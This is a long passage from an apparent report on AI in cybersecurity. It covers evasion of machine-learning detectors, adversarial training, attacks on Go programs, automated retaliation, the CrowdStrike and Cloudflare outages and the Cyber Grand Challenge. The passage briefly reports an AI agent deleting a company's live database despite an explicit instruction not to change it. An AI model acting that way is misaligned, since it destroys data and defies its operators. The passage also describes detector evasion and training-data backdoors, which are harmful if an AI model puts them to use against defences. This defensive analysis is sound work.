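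Proofpoint, which filters e-mail for organisations, kept its model private but wrote several spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs usually hide. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code that trained a copy of the model on scored messages. They could study the copy to see which words improved a message's score. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they used what they learned to get malicious e-mails past the live system.

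The National Vulnerability Database listed the flaw in *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020). Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated its severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company said the copied score was an intermediate value from a spam engine and the product did not use it to block viruses or other malware. It updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time for each recipient. These are good reasons to expect a copy to lose its value quickly. The company also advised customers to reject mail to addresses that did not exist, because automatic replies to such mail could return the scores to the sender. Customers could remove the scores from the headers without weakening the filter.

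*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) found that in real evasion cases, including this one, the attacker commonly starts by finding a way to query the model without limit. Blocking unlimited queries is often easier than making the model robust, but it does not help with a product such as Cylance's, which the attacker can buy and query at home.

### Training on attacks

The best-tested way to make a model itself more robust is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers for the altered inputs. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with the fast gradient sign method, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%, because random noise rarely comes close to the most damaging change.

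Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a formula:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner part, an attacker looks for the change δ to the input x, with size ‖δ‖ at most ε, that maximises the loss L for the correct label y. In the outer part, the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to minimise the average of this worst-case loss. E stands for the average over all inputs and labels. Ordinary training leaves out the "max" and minimises the average loss on unaltered inputs.

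Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it by taking many small gradient steps and moving the input back within the limit whenever a step took it outside. They started this search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and reached similar losses every time. This suggests, but does not prove, that other gradient-based attacks would not find inputs with much higher losses.

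Their best model for handwritten digits classified more than 89% correctly under the strongest attacks in their tests. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 46%. An ordinarily trained network gets almost nothing right under such attacks, so this was a big improvement, but the model still misclassified more than half of the photographs. Resisting the attacks also required much larger networks than the same tasks need without an attacker.

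The protection applies to the changes the developer allowed for in training. For pictures, a limit on how much each pixel may change roughly measures whether a person would notice. Malware has no equally good measure. In the Cylance case, the text added to the end of malicious files changed the files a great deal without changing what they did. A developer would have to train against every file that behaves like the original, and no simple measure of distance describes that set.

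Anderson and colleagues tried a practical version by adding 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's training data and retraining it. The evasion rate for new ransomware fell from 12% to 8%. Even this small gain is uncertain, because the tool they used to alter the files left recognisable traces, such as unusual section names. The detector may have learned to spot those traces, which an attacker using another tool would not leave.

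### Published defences that failed

Researchers proposed many other defences, and most failed against an adaptive attacker. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Seven made the gradient useless to an attacker, in some cases unintentionally. A defence can do this by passing the input through a step with no usable gradient, by changing the input at random, or by adding so many layers of calculation that the gradient becomes extremely small or large. Standard attacks then fail because they have no useful gradient to follow, but the adversarial examples still exist.

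Athalye and colleagues replaced the steps that had no usable gradient with smooth approximations when they calculated the gradient. Against random defences, they averaged the gradient over many draws, much as Lowd and Meek had expected spammers to do against a filter with partly random answers. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, reducing four of them to 0% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two other defences tested, did not depend on hidden gradients. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to what its developers had reported.

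Developers can check for signs of a hidden gradient before they publish. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, and an attacker who may make larger changes should succeed more often. If a test shows the opposite, the attack used in the test is probably weak.

In 2017 hardly any developers of defences against adversarial examples tested them against attacks designed for those defences, but by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) took 13 recent defences, almost all of which had passed such tests, and got past every one. Their attacks used no new techniques and were simpler than those the developers had tried, though no single attack worked on all 13. Many developers had reused an attack that had broken someone else's defence without adapting it to their own.

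Most of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested gave no extra protection. The researchers did not try to reduce every model's accuracy to 0%, and they did not conclude that the ideas behind the defences were worthless. Several defences that combined a new method with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is too weak, the model learns to resist only that attack.

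### Accuracy against robustness

Wyatt Hoffman, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (2021) that making a model harder to fool can make it less accurate. A model uses any pattern that helps it predict, even if the pattern is unrelated to the real cause. If most training pictures of wolves contain snow and most pictures of huskies do not, the model learns that snow means wolf. An attacker can fool it by adding snow to a picture of a husky. The developer can train the model to ignore snow, but the model then loses a clue that was usually right.

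In many fields, developers can weigh everyday accuracy against a remote risk of attack, but malware detectors face attackers all the time. Hoffman therefore sees a tradeoff between defending against two kinds of attack, in which a detector that better resists camouflage may miss more ordinary malware.

The evidence from pictures mostly supports the trade-off. In one exception, adversarial training on handwritten digits reduced errors on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave about 95% accuracy on unaltered photographs, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues gave about 87%. The trade-off was still one of the main drawbacks of adversarial training in 2026, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Hoffman acknowledges that security applications made up only a tiny fraction of research on robustness, so his claim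 about malware detectors is partly an extrapolation from pictures.

Whether hardening a detector is worth the drop in detection of ordinary malware depends on how much malware attackers camouflage. Suppose one detector catches 99% of ordinary malware and 10% of camouflaged malware, while a hardened one catches 95% and 70%. The hardened detector catches more in total once camouflaged files make up more than about 6% of all malware. But a detector that is easy to fool gives attackers a reason to use more camouflage, so a share measured before choosing a detector may be out of date a few months later.

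A rise in false alarms could be reason enough not to harden a detector. If hardening raised the share of harmless files wrongly flagged from 0.1% to 0.5%, analysts would have five times as many false alarms to check. To limit false alarms, developers usually set detectors to flag a file only when the evidence is strong. Anderson and colleagues point out that this leaves attackers more room, since they need only make a malicious file look doubtful, not harmless.

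What Hoffman calls a monotonic classifier can limit the damage by counting only signs that a file is malicious. Harmless features cannot lower its score, so an attacker gains nothing by adding them. This would have blocked the approach used against Cylance and the extra words used against spam filters. However, the attacker can still hide malicious features, for instance by compressing the file, and the classifier is less accurate overall because it ignores evidence that a file is harmless. By 2021, Microsoft's antivirus service was using three such models alongside other kinds of detector.

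Hoffman's strongest caveat is that a detector rarely works alone. A file that fools the detector still has to run, and another program can monitor it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't cause harm. Hoffman found that laboratory attacks on malware detectors seldom posed real threats, because the altered malware stopped working or another defense caught it. Companies that used learned detectors as one layer of several therefore did not worry much about adversarial examples. The argument is sound as long as the other layers do not share the weakness, but two models trained on similar data may have learned the same misleading pattern.

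### Malware detectors in 2026

Attacks that use only the detector's label have become much more effective since 2018. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to learn both how to alter an Android app and when to test it against the detector. Across seven detectors, it evaded detection in 78.8% of attempts on average. Judging by the improvement they report, the best earlier methods succeeded in roughly 57% to 65% of attempts. The program also needed fewer tests than other methods, which matters because a defender can notice or limit repeated tests. What it learned carried over to malware and detectors not used in its training.

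The 10% to 24% that Anderson and colleagues reported came from Windows files and a different detector, so comparing the figures gives only a rough measure of progress. Still, the learned attack in 2018 was hardly better than random changes, and a learned attack in 2026 succeeded most of the time. A detector's resistance to attacks from a few years ago is therefore weak evidence that it will resist current ones.

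McFadden and colleagues also used the same attack for adversarial training, and the resulting detectors resisted a wider range of attacks than detectors hardened with earlier methods. But developers have to repeat this training as attacks improve. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain why models are harder to fix than ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a few lines of code, whereas a model may need expensive retraining that makes it worse at its normal task. They expected some organisations to keep using models with known weaknesses and limit the damage by other means.

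When Musser and colleagues wrote, most attacks on learned models had taken place in research settings, although some evidence showed that real attackers used them too. Criminals have had little need for gradient-based attacks because simpler methods, such as compressing a file or stealing a password, have been enough. Better detectors make those methods less useful, and programs that learn to evade detectors reduce the skill an attacker needs.

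### Superhuman Go programs with a blind spot

Even a highly capable system can have such weaknesses. The board game Go is a good test, because programs play it far better than any human and learn it by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the new program.

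The attacking program did not play Go well, but it beat KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, probably because such positions had seldom come up in its practice games against itself. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs that the attacking program had not trained against.

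In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to repair the weakness. They tested a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on positions from the attack, and a new attacking program beat it in 91% of games. They also trained an attacker and a defender against each other in turn for nine rounds, but a new attacker still won 81% of games against the final defender. A Go program built on a different type of neural network lost 78% of its games. The repaired programs resisted the original attack, but most of the new attacks that succeeded were variations on the ring.

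Go should be easier to defend than a computer network, since the rules never change and the defender can see the whole board. But the attackers had one large advantage in being able to practise without limit against a fixed copy of the program. Someone who buys an antivirus product and tests files against it at home has much the same advantage until the next update. An attacker who has to practise on a live service leaves traces, and the model may change before they find an input that fools it.

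### Deepfakes

A similar contest is under way over deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos that AI has made or altered, often to show people doing or saying things they never did. Detectors look for traces left by the generating software, such as unnatural textures or sounds, but newer generators leave different traces. Chandra and colleagues, in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), collected material that had circulated on social media and elsewhere in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, the best freely available detectors scored 50% lower on the videos than on older test collections, 48% lower on the audio and 45% lower on the images. Commercial detectors and detectors retrained on the new material did better but were still less accurate than human forensic analysts. The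 people who made these fakes may not have been trying to fool a detector, so an adaptive attacker who tests each fake against detectors before releasing it could evade them more often.

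## Automatic response: escalation between states and self-inflicted outages, 2014 to 2026

When a detector only raises alarms, people can catch its mistakes before they do harm. Many security programs also block or disconnect whatever set off the alarm. In August 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), alleged that the agency was working on a program that would go further and attack the apparent source.

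The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* summarises what Snowden told the magazine Wired. The program, called MonsterMind, would search network traffic for patterns marking the start of a foreign attack and could retaliate without human involvement. The NSA declined to comment on the details, so the claim rests on Snowden's account.

Snowden objected that attackers often route their traffic through other countries. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might end up "shooting back at a Russian hospital". The country hit might then retaliate, so one person could set two states against each other, according to The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014). Popular Science's *Edward Snowden Reveals NSA’s MonsterMind Program* compared MonsterMind to a film in which an automatic nuclear deterrent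 destroys the world, but considered the stakes far lower. Most cyberattacks at the time stole data, and only a few broke machinery.

### Why the apparent source is often innocent

Every internet packet carries a return address, which the sending computer fills in itself. A false address is little use for breaking into a system, because the replies go to someone else and the exchange stops. It works well for flooding a target with traffic, which requires no replies. For a break-in, the attacker usually takes over somebody else's computer and works through it, so the victim's logs show the real address of that hijacked computer.

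To trace the attack further, investigators need records from the owner of that computer, then from the owner of the one before it, possibly in several countries. A US House subcommittee concluded in 2010 that tracing every interaction was "impractical and quite likely unconstitutional".

Attackers can also plant evidence. Malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces copied from a group linked to North Korea. Researchers took several weeks to show that the traces were forged, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A program that retaliated within seconds would have had little evidence other than the forged traces.

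A defender can block an attack without knowing who is behind it. Dropping all traffic from a hijacked hospital computer stops the attack along that route, though the hospital temporarily loses its connection to the defender. A counterattack on the same computer could damage the hospital and leave the attacker free to move to another machine.

Attackers can turn automatic blocking against the people it protects. Suppose a company's program blocks any address that sends it ten suspicious packets. An attacker who forges the address of the company's payment processor can make the program cut off the processor. The defender can prevent this by blocking only addresses that have completed a two-way exchange, which is hard to do with a forged address.

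Some attacks of this kind need no forgery. If a company locks an account after five wrong passwords, an attacker with a list of 1,000 user names can lock out the whole staff with 5,000 requests. At the rate of the November attack on Perplexity, that would take less than 90 seconds.

False alarms can spread between companies too. In 2015 the antivirus company Kaspersky faced accusations that it had uploaded fake malware samples to VirusTotal, a shared scanning service, so that competitors' products would flag legitimate files. Kaspersky denied it. Such a method would work on any detector that learns from shared samples without checking them.

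### Would learned defences push states to intrude earlier?

*AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* (Hoffman, 2021) described a slower way that automated defence could lead states into conflict, even if nobody builds a MonsterMind. Hoffman presents it as a speculative worst case, which assumes that leading states will build capable automated defences and that what researchers have learned about fooling machine-learning systems will still apply to those defences.

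The argument begins with the difficulty of repairing a learned defence, since retraining it to resist one deception may leave it open to another. The evidence for this has held up well since 2021, as the repaired Go programs and the malware detectors of 2026 showed. But attackers can often bypass the detector, as Hoffman acknowledges. CrowdStrike, a US security company, reports that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. This suggests that fooling a malware detector is seldom the hardest part of an attacker's work, although attackers may still face a learned defence, because some defences against malware-free intrusions also use machine learning.

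Hoffman then argues that a state planning an attack will want to study the defence long before it attacks. Anyone can buy a commercial product and test it, but a military network's own detector is not on sale, and probing it may alert its operators. The attacker therefore has a reason to break in while the system is still in development. It could copy the model or the training data, or plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model accept a malicious file. In one experiment Hoffman cites, tampering with 1% of the training data let files with a chosen set of features through 97% of the time.

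This step looks weaker than it did in 2021. Inside knowledge of a detector is less useful now that attackers have better methods, which need only the detector's labels and fewer tests. A stolen model also loses its value as the defender retrains the original, so the intruder has to keep returning and risks discovery each time. Sabotaging a supplier avoids some of these problems, because a backdoor in a widely used model can carry over into models built from it.

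Defenders have a similar reason to intrude. They cannot train a system against every possible attack, so they want to know which ones a particular rival has prepared. A state that finds a rival's malware in the rival's own network can write a signature for it and protect many systems at once. But attacks that fool one model often fool others, so a state can also improve its defences without intruding, by studying attacks on other people's models.

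The hardest problem arises when a state discovers an intruder, because spying requires much the same access as preparing an attack. If the intruder has copied a defensive model, the owner cannot quickly tell whether the intruder has also found a flaw in it. In a crisis, the owner might assume so and strike first. The intruder might want to use the flaw before the next round of training removes it. This ambiguity exists with or without machine learning, so this part of the argument depends less on Hoffman's forecasts than the rest does.

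The main evidence against the argument is that states have spied on and sabotaged each other's networks for decades and have rarely responded with force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Some researchers think cyber operations can even relieve tension, because they let a government respond without violence. Cyberattacks also take time to prepare, which makes immediate retaliation difficult. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, whose work Hoffman builds on, reply that cyber operations have steadily grown in scope and scale, and that the restraint may not last through a serious crisis.

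The record is good evidence that ordinary espionage between rivals will not start a war, but much weaker evidence about automatic retaliation, because the governments in those cases usually had days or weeks to decide how to respond.

### When automated systems react to each other

Two programs can drive each other to extremes even if each follows a sensible rule. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price the same textbook on fly genetics. The first seller's program priced the book at 0.9983 times the second seller's price, to be slightly cheaper. The second seller's program priced it at about 1.2706 times the first seller's price, perhaps because the second seller had no copy and planned to buy one if a customer ordered it.

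Each round raised the prices by about 27% (0.9983 × 1.2706 ≈ 1.268). At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $1 million after 39 rounds. Michael Eisen, the biologist who worked out the multipliers, saw the price peak at about $23.7 million before it fell back to $106. A price cap in either program would have stopped the rise.

When two states' software automatically answers each other's probes, the exchange grows if the product of their multipliers (the average number of probes each sends per probe received) is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Suppose one state's software answers each probe with 1.2 probes on average, and the other's answers with 0.9. The product is 1.08, so the number of probes doubles about every nine rounds. If the second state's software answered with 0.8, the product would be 0.96 and the probing would fade. Faster software does not affect whether the exchange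 grows, but it gives people less time to notice. The first doubling takes about nine days at one round a day, and about nine seconds at one round a second. Real responses also differ in type as well as number, so a single multiplier can only illustrate the danger.

Stock markets have had to deal with this problem. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell several per cent within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. US regulators found that one investor's program had been selling futures contracts, whose value follows the stock market, at a rate set to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. The exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Regulators later extended such pauses,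 called circuit breakers, to individual shares.

A circuit breaker works because an exchange can halt all its trading at once. Nobody can do that to states in conflict, and an attacker could use any pause to get further. Exchanges also know who placed each order and can sometimes cancel trades, but nobody can recall stolen data. A state can still set its own software to stop responding after a fixed number of actions until a person restarts it.

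### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 an automatic defence caused worldwide disruption without any attacker. CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On Windows, part of it ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Software running there can monitor and stop almost anything on the machine, but an error in it can crash the whole system.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. The company released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and other customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released rules for detecting new attack techniques without these stages because it wanted to respond quickly to new threats. According to TechTarget's *Lessons learned from CrowdStrike's automation errors*, those rules went to everyone,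 even customers who had arranged staged releases of their own.

CrowdStrike released two new rules at 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that rules of this type had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but the program that applied them received only 20 values. Earlier rules and CrowdStrike's test rules had accepted anything in the last field, so the program had never tried to read a 21st value. One of the new rules required a particular value there, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic check had approved the rule because the check was designed on the assumption that the program would receive 21 values.

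CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Restarting the affected machines did not fix them, because the software loaded again as Windows started. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices. This was less than 1% of all Windows devices, but many belonged to organisations that ran critical services, including airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. TechTarget cites an estimate of $5.4 billion in direct losses. About 99% of the Windows machines that normally reported to CrowdStrike were back online by July 29.

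AI did not cause the crash. CrowdStrike's engineers wrote the rules, and the company says this part of the product is separate from its machine-learning models. But the contest with attackers contributed, because it was why the company released the rules so quickly.

A staged release would have greatly reduced the damage. If CrowdStrike had first sent the rules to 1% of the affected machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The rest would have gone without the new rules for another hour. CrowdStrike could have done this because, unlike Welchia's author, it controlled its releases.

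CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of values and stopped the program from reading past the end of the list. It now tests every field with a specific value. It releases new rules to one group of machines at a time, pausing after each so that staff can look for crashes or a rise in false alarms. Customers can decide when and where to install the rules. The company's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* lists the staged process as complete.

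Microsoft met security companies in September 2024 to discuss making Windows more resilient, and kept working with them on how their products handle updates and disruptions, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). On November 17, 2026, it released a platform that lets their products monitor and block activity while running outside the kernel, as Microsoft's *What's next* describes. CrowdStrike plans to support the platform in early 2027 but keep its existing protection in the kernel, where a fault could still crash a machine.

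Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar failure in November 2025. Its system for recognising bots depends on a file listing the features that a machine-learning model uses to score each visitor. A change to database permissions added extra entries to this file and doubled its size (Cloudflare, 2025). Cloudflare's network then copied the file to every machine. The file exceeded the software's size limit, and the software failed (Cloudflare, quoted in Willison, 2025).

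Engadget's *Cloudflare outage was not caused by a cyber attack* reports that Cloudflare at first wrongly suspected someone was flooding its network with traffic. An automatic system that made the same mistake and retaliated would have hit someone innocent.

### Many organisations, one product

Sharing a product can make failures more disruptive without making them more frequent. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals uses a different security product, and each product has a 1% chance per year of shutting its hospital down for a day. About ten hospitals a year shut down for a day, usually on different days, so their neighbours can take the patients. If all 1,000 use the same product, the average over many years is the same, but all the hospitals shut down together about once a century.

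Organisations that suffer such an outage may also recover little of the cost. A US judge dismissed lawsuits against CrowdStrike by delayed airline passengers and by the company's shareholders, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. Delta Air Lines, which had cancelled thousands of flights, was still suing CrowdStrike at the start of 2026.

Shared products have advantages. CrowdStrike can use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others, and a small organisation that chose a less common product might get worse protection. Variety in products is most valuable among organisations that have to stand in for one another.

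The same problem arises when one organisation uses two detectors as separate layers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts a formula from research on software reliability to the case where one AI model writes code and another checks it. For two detectors, A and B, it reads:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + Cov(A, B)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the detectors tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose 10% of attacks are hard, and each detector misses 55% of those and 5% of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% overall. If their misses were unrelated, only 1% of attacks would get past both. Because both are weaker on hard attacks, 3.25% get past both, even if their misses are unrelated within each group. If the second detector is an exact copy of the first, 10% get past both and the copy adds no protection.

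Experiments suggest that AI-written programs also tend to share errors. In one that Ghanem cites, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been unrelated. In another, models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. Buying models from different companies may not help much, because they learn from much of the same public data. A fixed rule, such as a limit on which files a program may open, does not share a model's blind spots, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has measured how often the models that write, defend and test the same software fail together.

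### Limiting what software may do alone

Ghanem suggests deciding how much freedom to give an automatic defence by asking how much harm a mistake would cause, whether someone could undo it, and how little time there is to act. It also matters whether an independent check is available and whether an attacker can influence the information the software uses. Ghanem considers the ability to undo a mistake the most important of these factors. In 2025 an AI agent deleted a company's live database despite an explicit instruction not to change it, and the data survived only because the platform had kept a copy.

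Defenders can limit automatic action in several ways, each with a different cost in time.

| Limit | Delay before the software acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary blocks that expire | None | The attacker can return when the block ends |
| A cap on the number of actions | None until the software reaches the cap | An attacker can use up the cap with decoys |
| Human approval of each action | Minutes or longer | Fast attackers finish first, and tired reviewers approve without checking |

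The detector in the earlier example would cut off about 100 innocent users for each attacker it blocked. If each block lasts 15 minutes, those users lose a total of 25 hours of access. That may be acceptable for a shopping site but not for a hospital. The loss would be far greater if each block lasted until someone reviewed it.

A cap on automatic disconnections protects against errors that affect every machine at once. If software may disconnect at most 50 machines an hour, a faulty rule would take 200 hours to shut down a network of 10,000, so staff have time to stop it. But an attacker can use up the cap by setting off 50 false alarms, then continue the real intrusion until a person responds or the hour ends.

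Requiring approval for every action protects best against rare mistakes with serious consequences, provided that people have time to think. But CrowdStrike reports that the fastest intruders spread from the first machine to another in 27 seconds, and a reviewer who needs two minutes per alarm would take about 340 hours to get through the example's roughly 10,100 alarms. Ghanem expects that under such pressure, checking a sample of reversible actions afterwards would catch more mistakes than asking people to approve every one, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

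A reasonable compromise is to let software take reversible steps within fixed limits and to require approval for anything else. Ghanem would let software block an address temporarily, but not isolate a working server unless the organisation has tested an automatic way to restore it. Microsoft's security agents, announced in November 2026, work similarly. They can start a response when an incident meets conditions the customer has set, but people must approve high-impact actions, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more*.

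The deleted database showed that limits on an agent should not depend on the agent following its instructions. Restrictions on what its account can do hold even when it makes a bad plan. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) also warn in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* that agents become harder to predict and audit as they gain autonomy.

### Restraint between states

A program like MonsterMind would do badly on nearly all of Ghanem's criteria. Damage to a foreign hospital may be impossible to undo, the attacker controls much of the evidence, and a reliable independent check takes time. Speed is a weak argument for automatic retaliation, because the defender can usually block the traffic first and decide later whether to retaliate.

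States have accepted part of this reasoning. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a direct line for serious cyber incidents, so that officials could ask about an apparent attack before responding. The line is useful only if software does not respond before they can call. In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts, including members from the United States, Russia and China, wrote that signs that an attack came from a country's territory or computers may not be enough to blame its government. The group also asked states to consider an incident's wider context and the difficulty of attributing it. These norms are voluntary and set no specific limit on automatic retaliation. In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement did not cover cyber operations.

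## Machines against machines in hacking contests, 2016 to 2026

Victims of intrusions rarely publish enough to show how well an automatic defence performed, and nobody can rerun a real attack to see how a different defence would have done. Contests avoid both problems because the organisers record every move and can repeat the set-up. In an attack/defence contest, each side protects its own systems while attacking the other side's copies, so both start with the same flaws. The results depend heavily on the scoring rules, especially on how many points a side loses when its own defence stops a system from working.

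### The Cyber Grand Challenge

On August 4, 2016, seven computer systems competed without human help in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the contest. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* explains that the agency modelled it on tournaments for human experts. DARPA (2016) cited estimates that software flaws lasted 10 months on average before someone found and patched them, and it wanted machines that could do both in seconds.

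The organisers wrote 82 small network programs for the final and put at least one flaw in each. The programs ran on a simplified operating system with seven basic functions. Over 96 rounds, usually with 15 programs in play at once, each system looked for flaws, patched its own copies and attacked those of its six rivals. An attack succeeded if it crashed a program in a way the attacker controlled, which represented taking over the machine, or made the program reveal four bytes of secret data, which represented theft.

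Language models played no part. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) describes how the team's system, Mechanical Phish, combined two older methods. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. It can handle fairly large programs but tends to get stuck at checks, such as a password check. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and calculates which values would pass the check. It becomes too slow on large programs because every branch adds to the paths it has to follow. Mechanical Phish passed inputs back and forth between the two methods so that each could make up for the other's weaknesses.

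### What a patch cost

Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, who designed the scoring, started from the problem that a perfectly secure program is easy to write if it does not have to do anything. In the qualifying round, at least one team had earned points by making a program quit whenever it reached the faulty instruction, according to Team Shellphish. In the final, each program earned its owner this many points per round:

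score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

| Factor | Range | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | Whether the program still worked, and how much extra time, memory and storage it used |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no rival's attack on the program succeeded, 1 if any did |
| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the owner successfully attacked |

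A system that did nothing earned 200 points for a program that no rival attacked and 100 for one that a rival exploited. A system that blocked every attack and exploited all six rivals earned 400. Because the formula multiplied the factors, a program that no longer worked earned zero points, however secure it was.

Whenever a system replaced a program, the organisers set the program's availability to zero for one round to represent downtime. Patching a program that nobody was attacking therefore lost the system 200 points. If a rival was already exploiting the program, the patch lost only 100 points in that round and gained 100 in every later round in which it stopped the attack, so one such round made up the loss. The best plan was to patch only in response to a successful attack, but the systems had difficulty detecting one. Programs sometimes crashed for other reasons, and replaying the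 recorded traffic did not reliably reproduce an attack.

Rivals could also download each patch during the lost round, work out which flaw it fixed and exploit that flaw against anyone who had not patched yet. Price and colleagues wanted rivals to be able to find new flaws that a patch had introduced by accident.

Fear of losing availability also discouraged teams from using other defences. They could filter network traffic to block attacks, but filtering slowed the programs by an amount the teams could not measure beforehand, and only two used it.

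### Traps for other machines

Since rivals could inspect its patches, Team Shellphish added code to make them harder to analyse. Some of this code detected emulators, programs that imitate a computer and that analysts often use to study unknown software, and made them hang. Other code created so many possible paths that symbolic execution would become very slow. Mechanical Phish also planted fake flaws, which seemed to leak secret data or offer a way in but were of no use to an attacker. The traps also caused some of the patched programs to break the organisers' live display for the audience.

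Mechanical Phish also put a real back door in every patch, in case a rival copied the patch and used it. Opening the back door required the answer to a puzzle. Team Shellphish could work out all the answers in advance, but a rival could not find one within the ten seconds an attack was allowed to last. Several other teams planted back doors, according to Price and colleagues, but no team ran a rival's patch that contained one. One team had more success with a decoy that looked like a simple flaw but could not be reached on the contest's hardware. Several rivals built useless attacks on it.

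These traps largely defeated the purpose of letting rivals inspect patches. Team Shellphish did not dare to run its heavier analysis on other teams' patches and knew of no team that did. Price and colleagues found no case of a rival exploiting a flaw that a patch had accidentally introduced. Outside a contest, the same tricks would stop customers from checking what a supplier's patch does.

### A system that did nothing would have come third

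Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with 270,042 points. Xandra came second with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish third with 254,452. A fault stopped Mayhem from doing much in the second half of the contest, and its last successful attack came in round 49, but it still earned 200 points a round for every program that nobody exploited.

The blogger fuzyll (2016) analysed the raw scores in *the only winning move* and calculated that a system that did nothing would have scored 258,500 points and come third. Team Shellphish estimated 255,678 points, which would also have meant third place. fuzyll's total implies that an attack succeeded in only 259 of 1,422 cases (18%), counting each program in each round as one case.

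Mechanical Phish had patched on the assumption that rivals would exploit about 70% of the programs, but they exploited 20 of the 82, or 24%. It produced patches for 78 programs and had to withdraw 17, 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it too much. In tests before the contest, fewer than 2% of patches had failed in these ways. Team Shellphish estimates that it lost about 17,000 points to downtime. It would have come second if it had never patched, and first if it had waited to patch each program until it had launched its own attack on the rivals' copies.

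In round 39, one of Mechanical Phish's patches was followed by a steep drop in the measured performance of its other patched programs. It responded by withdrawing all its patches, which caused more downtime. Over the next three rounds it scored 3,808 points, while a system that did nothing would have scored 8,700, so it lost points without any rival having to act.

The organisers also had trouble measuring availability. In each program's first round, before anyone could patch it, all teams ran identical copies and should have received identical scores. Their averages differed by up to 1.6 percentage points, enough to change some of the lower rankings.

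The estimates for doing nothing assume that the other systems would have attacked in the same way. Some attacks may have failed only because every rival had patched, and would have worked against a system that did nothing. The scoring also made leaving programs unpatched look safer than it is. Each of the 62 programs that nobody exploited still contained a flaw its authors knew how to exploit, and patching would have been more worthwhile against stronger opponents.

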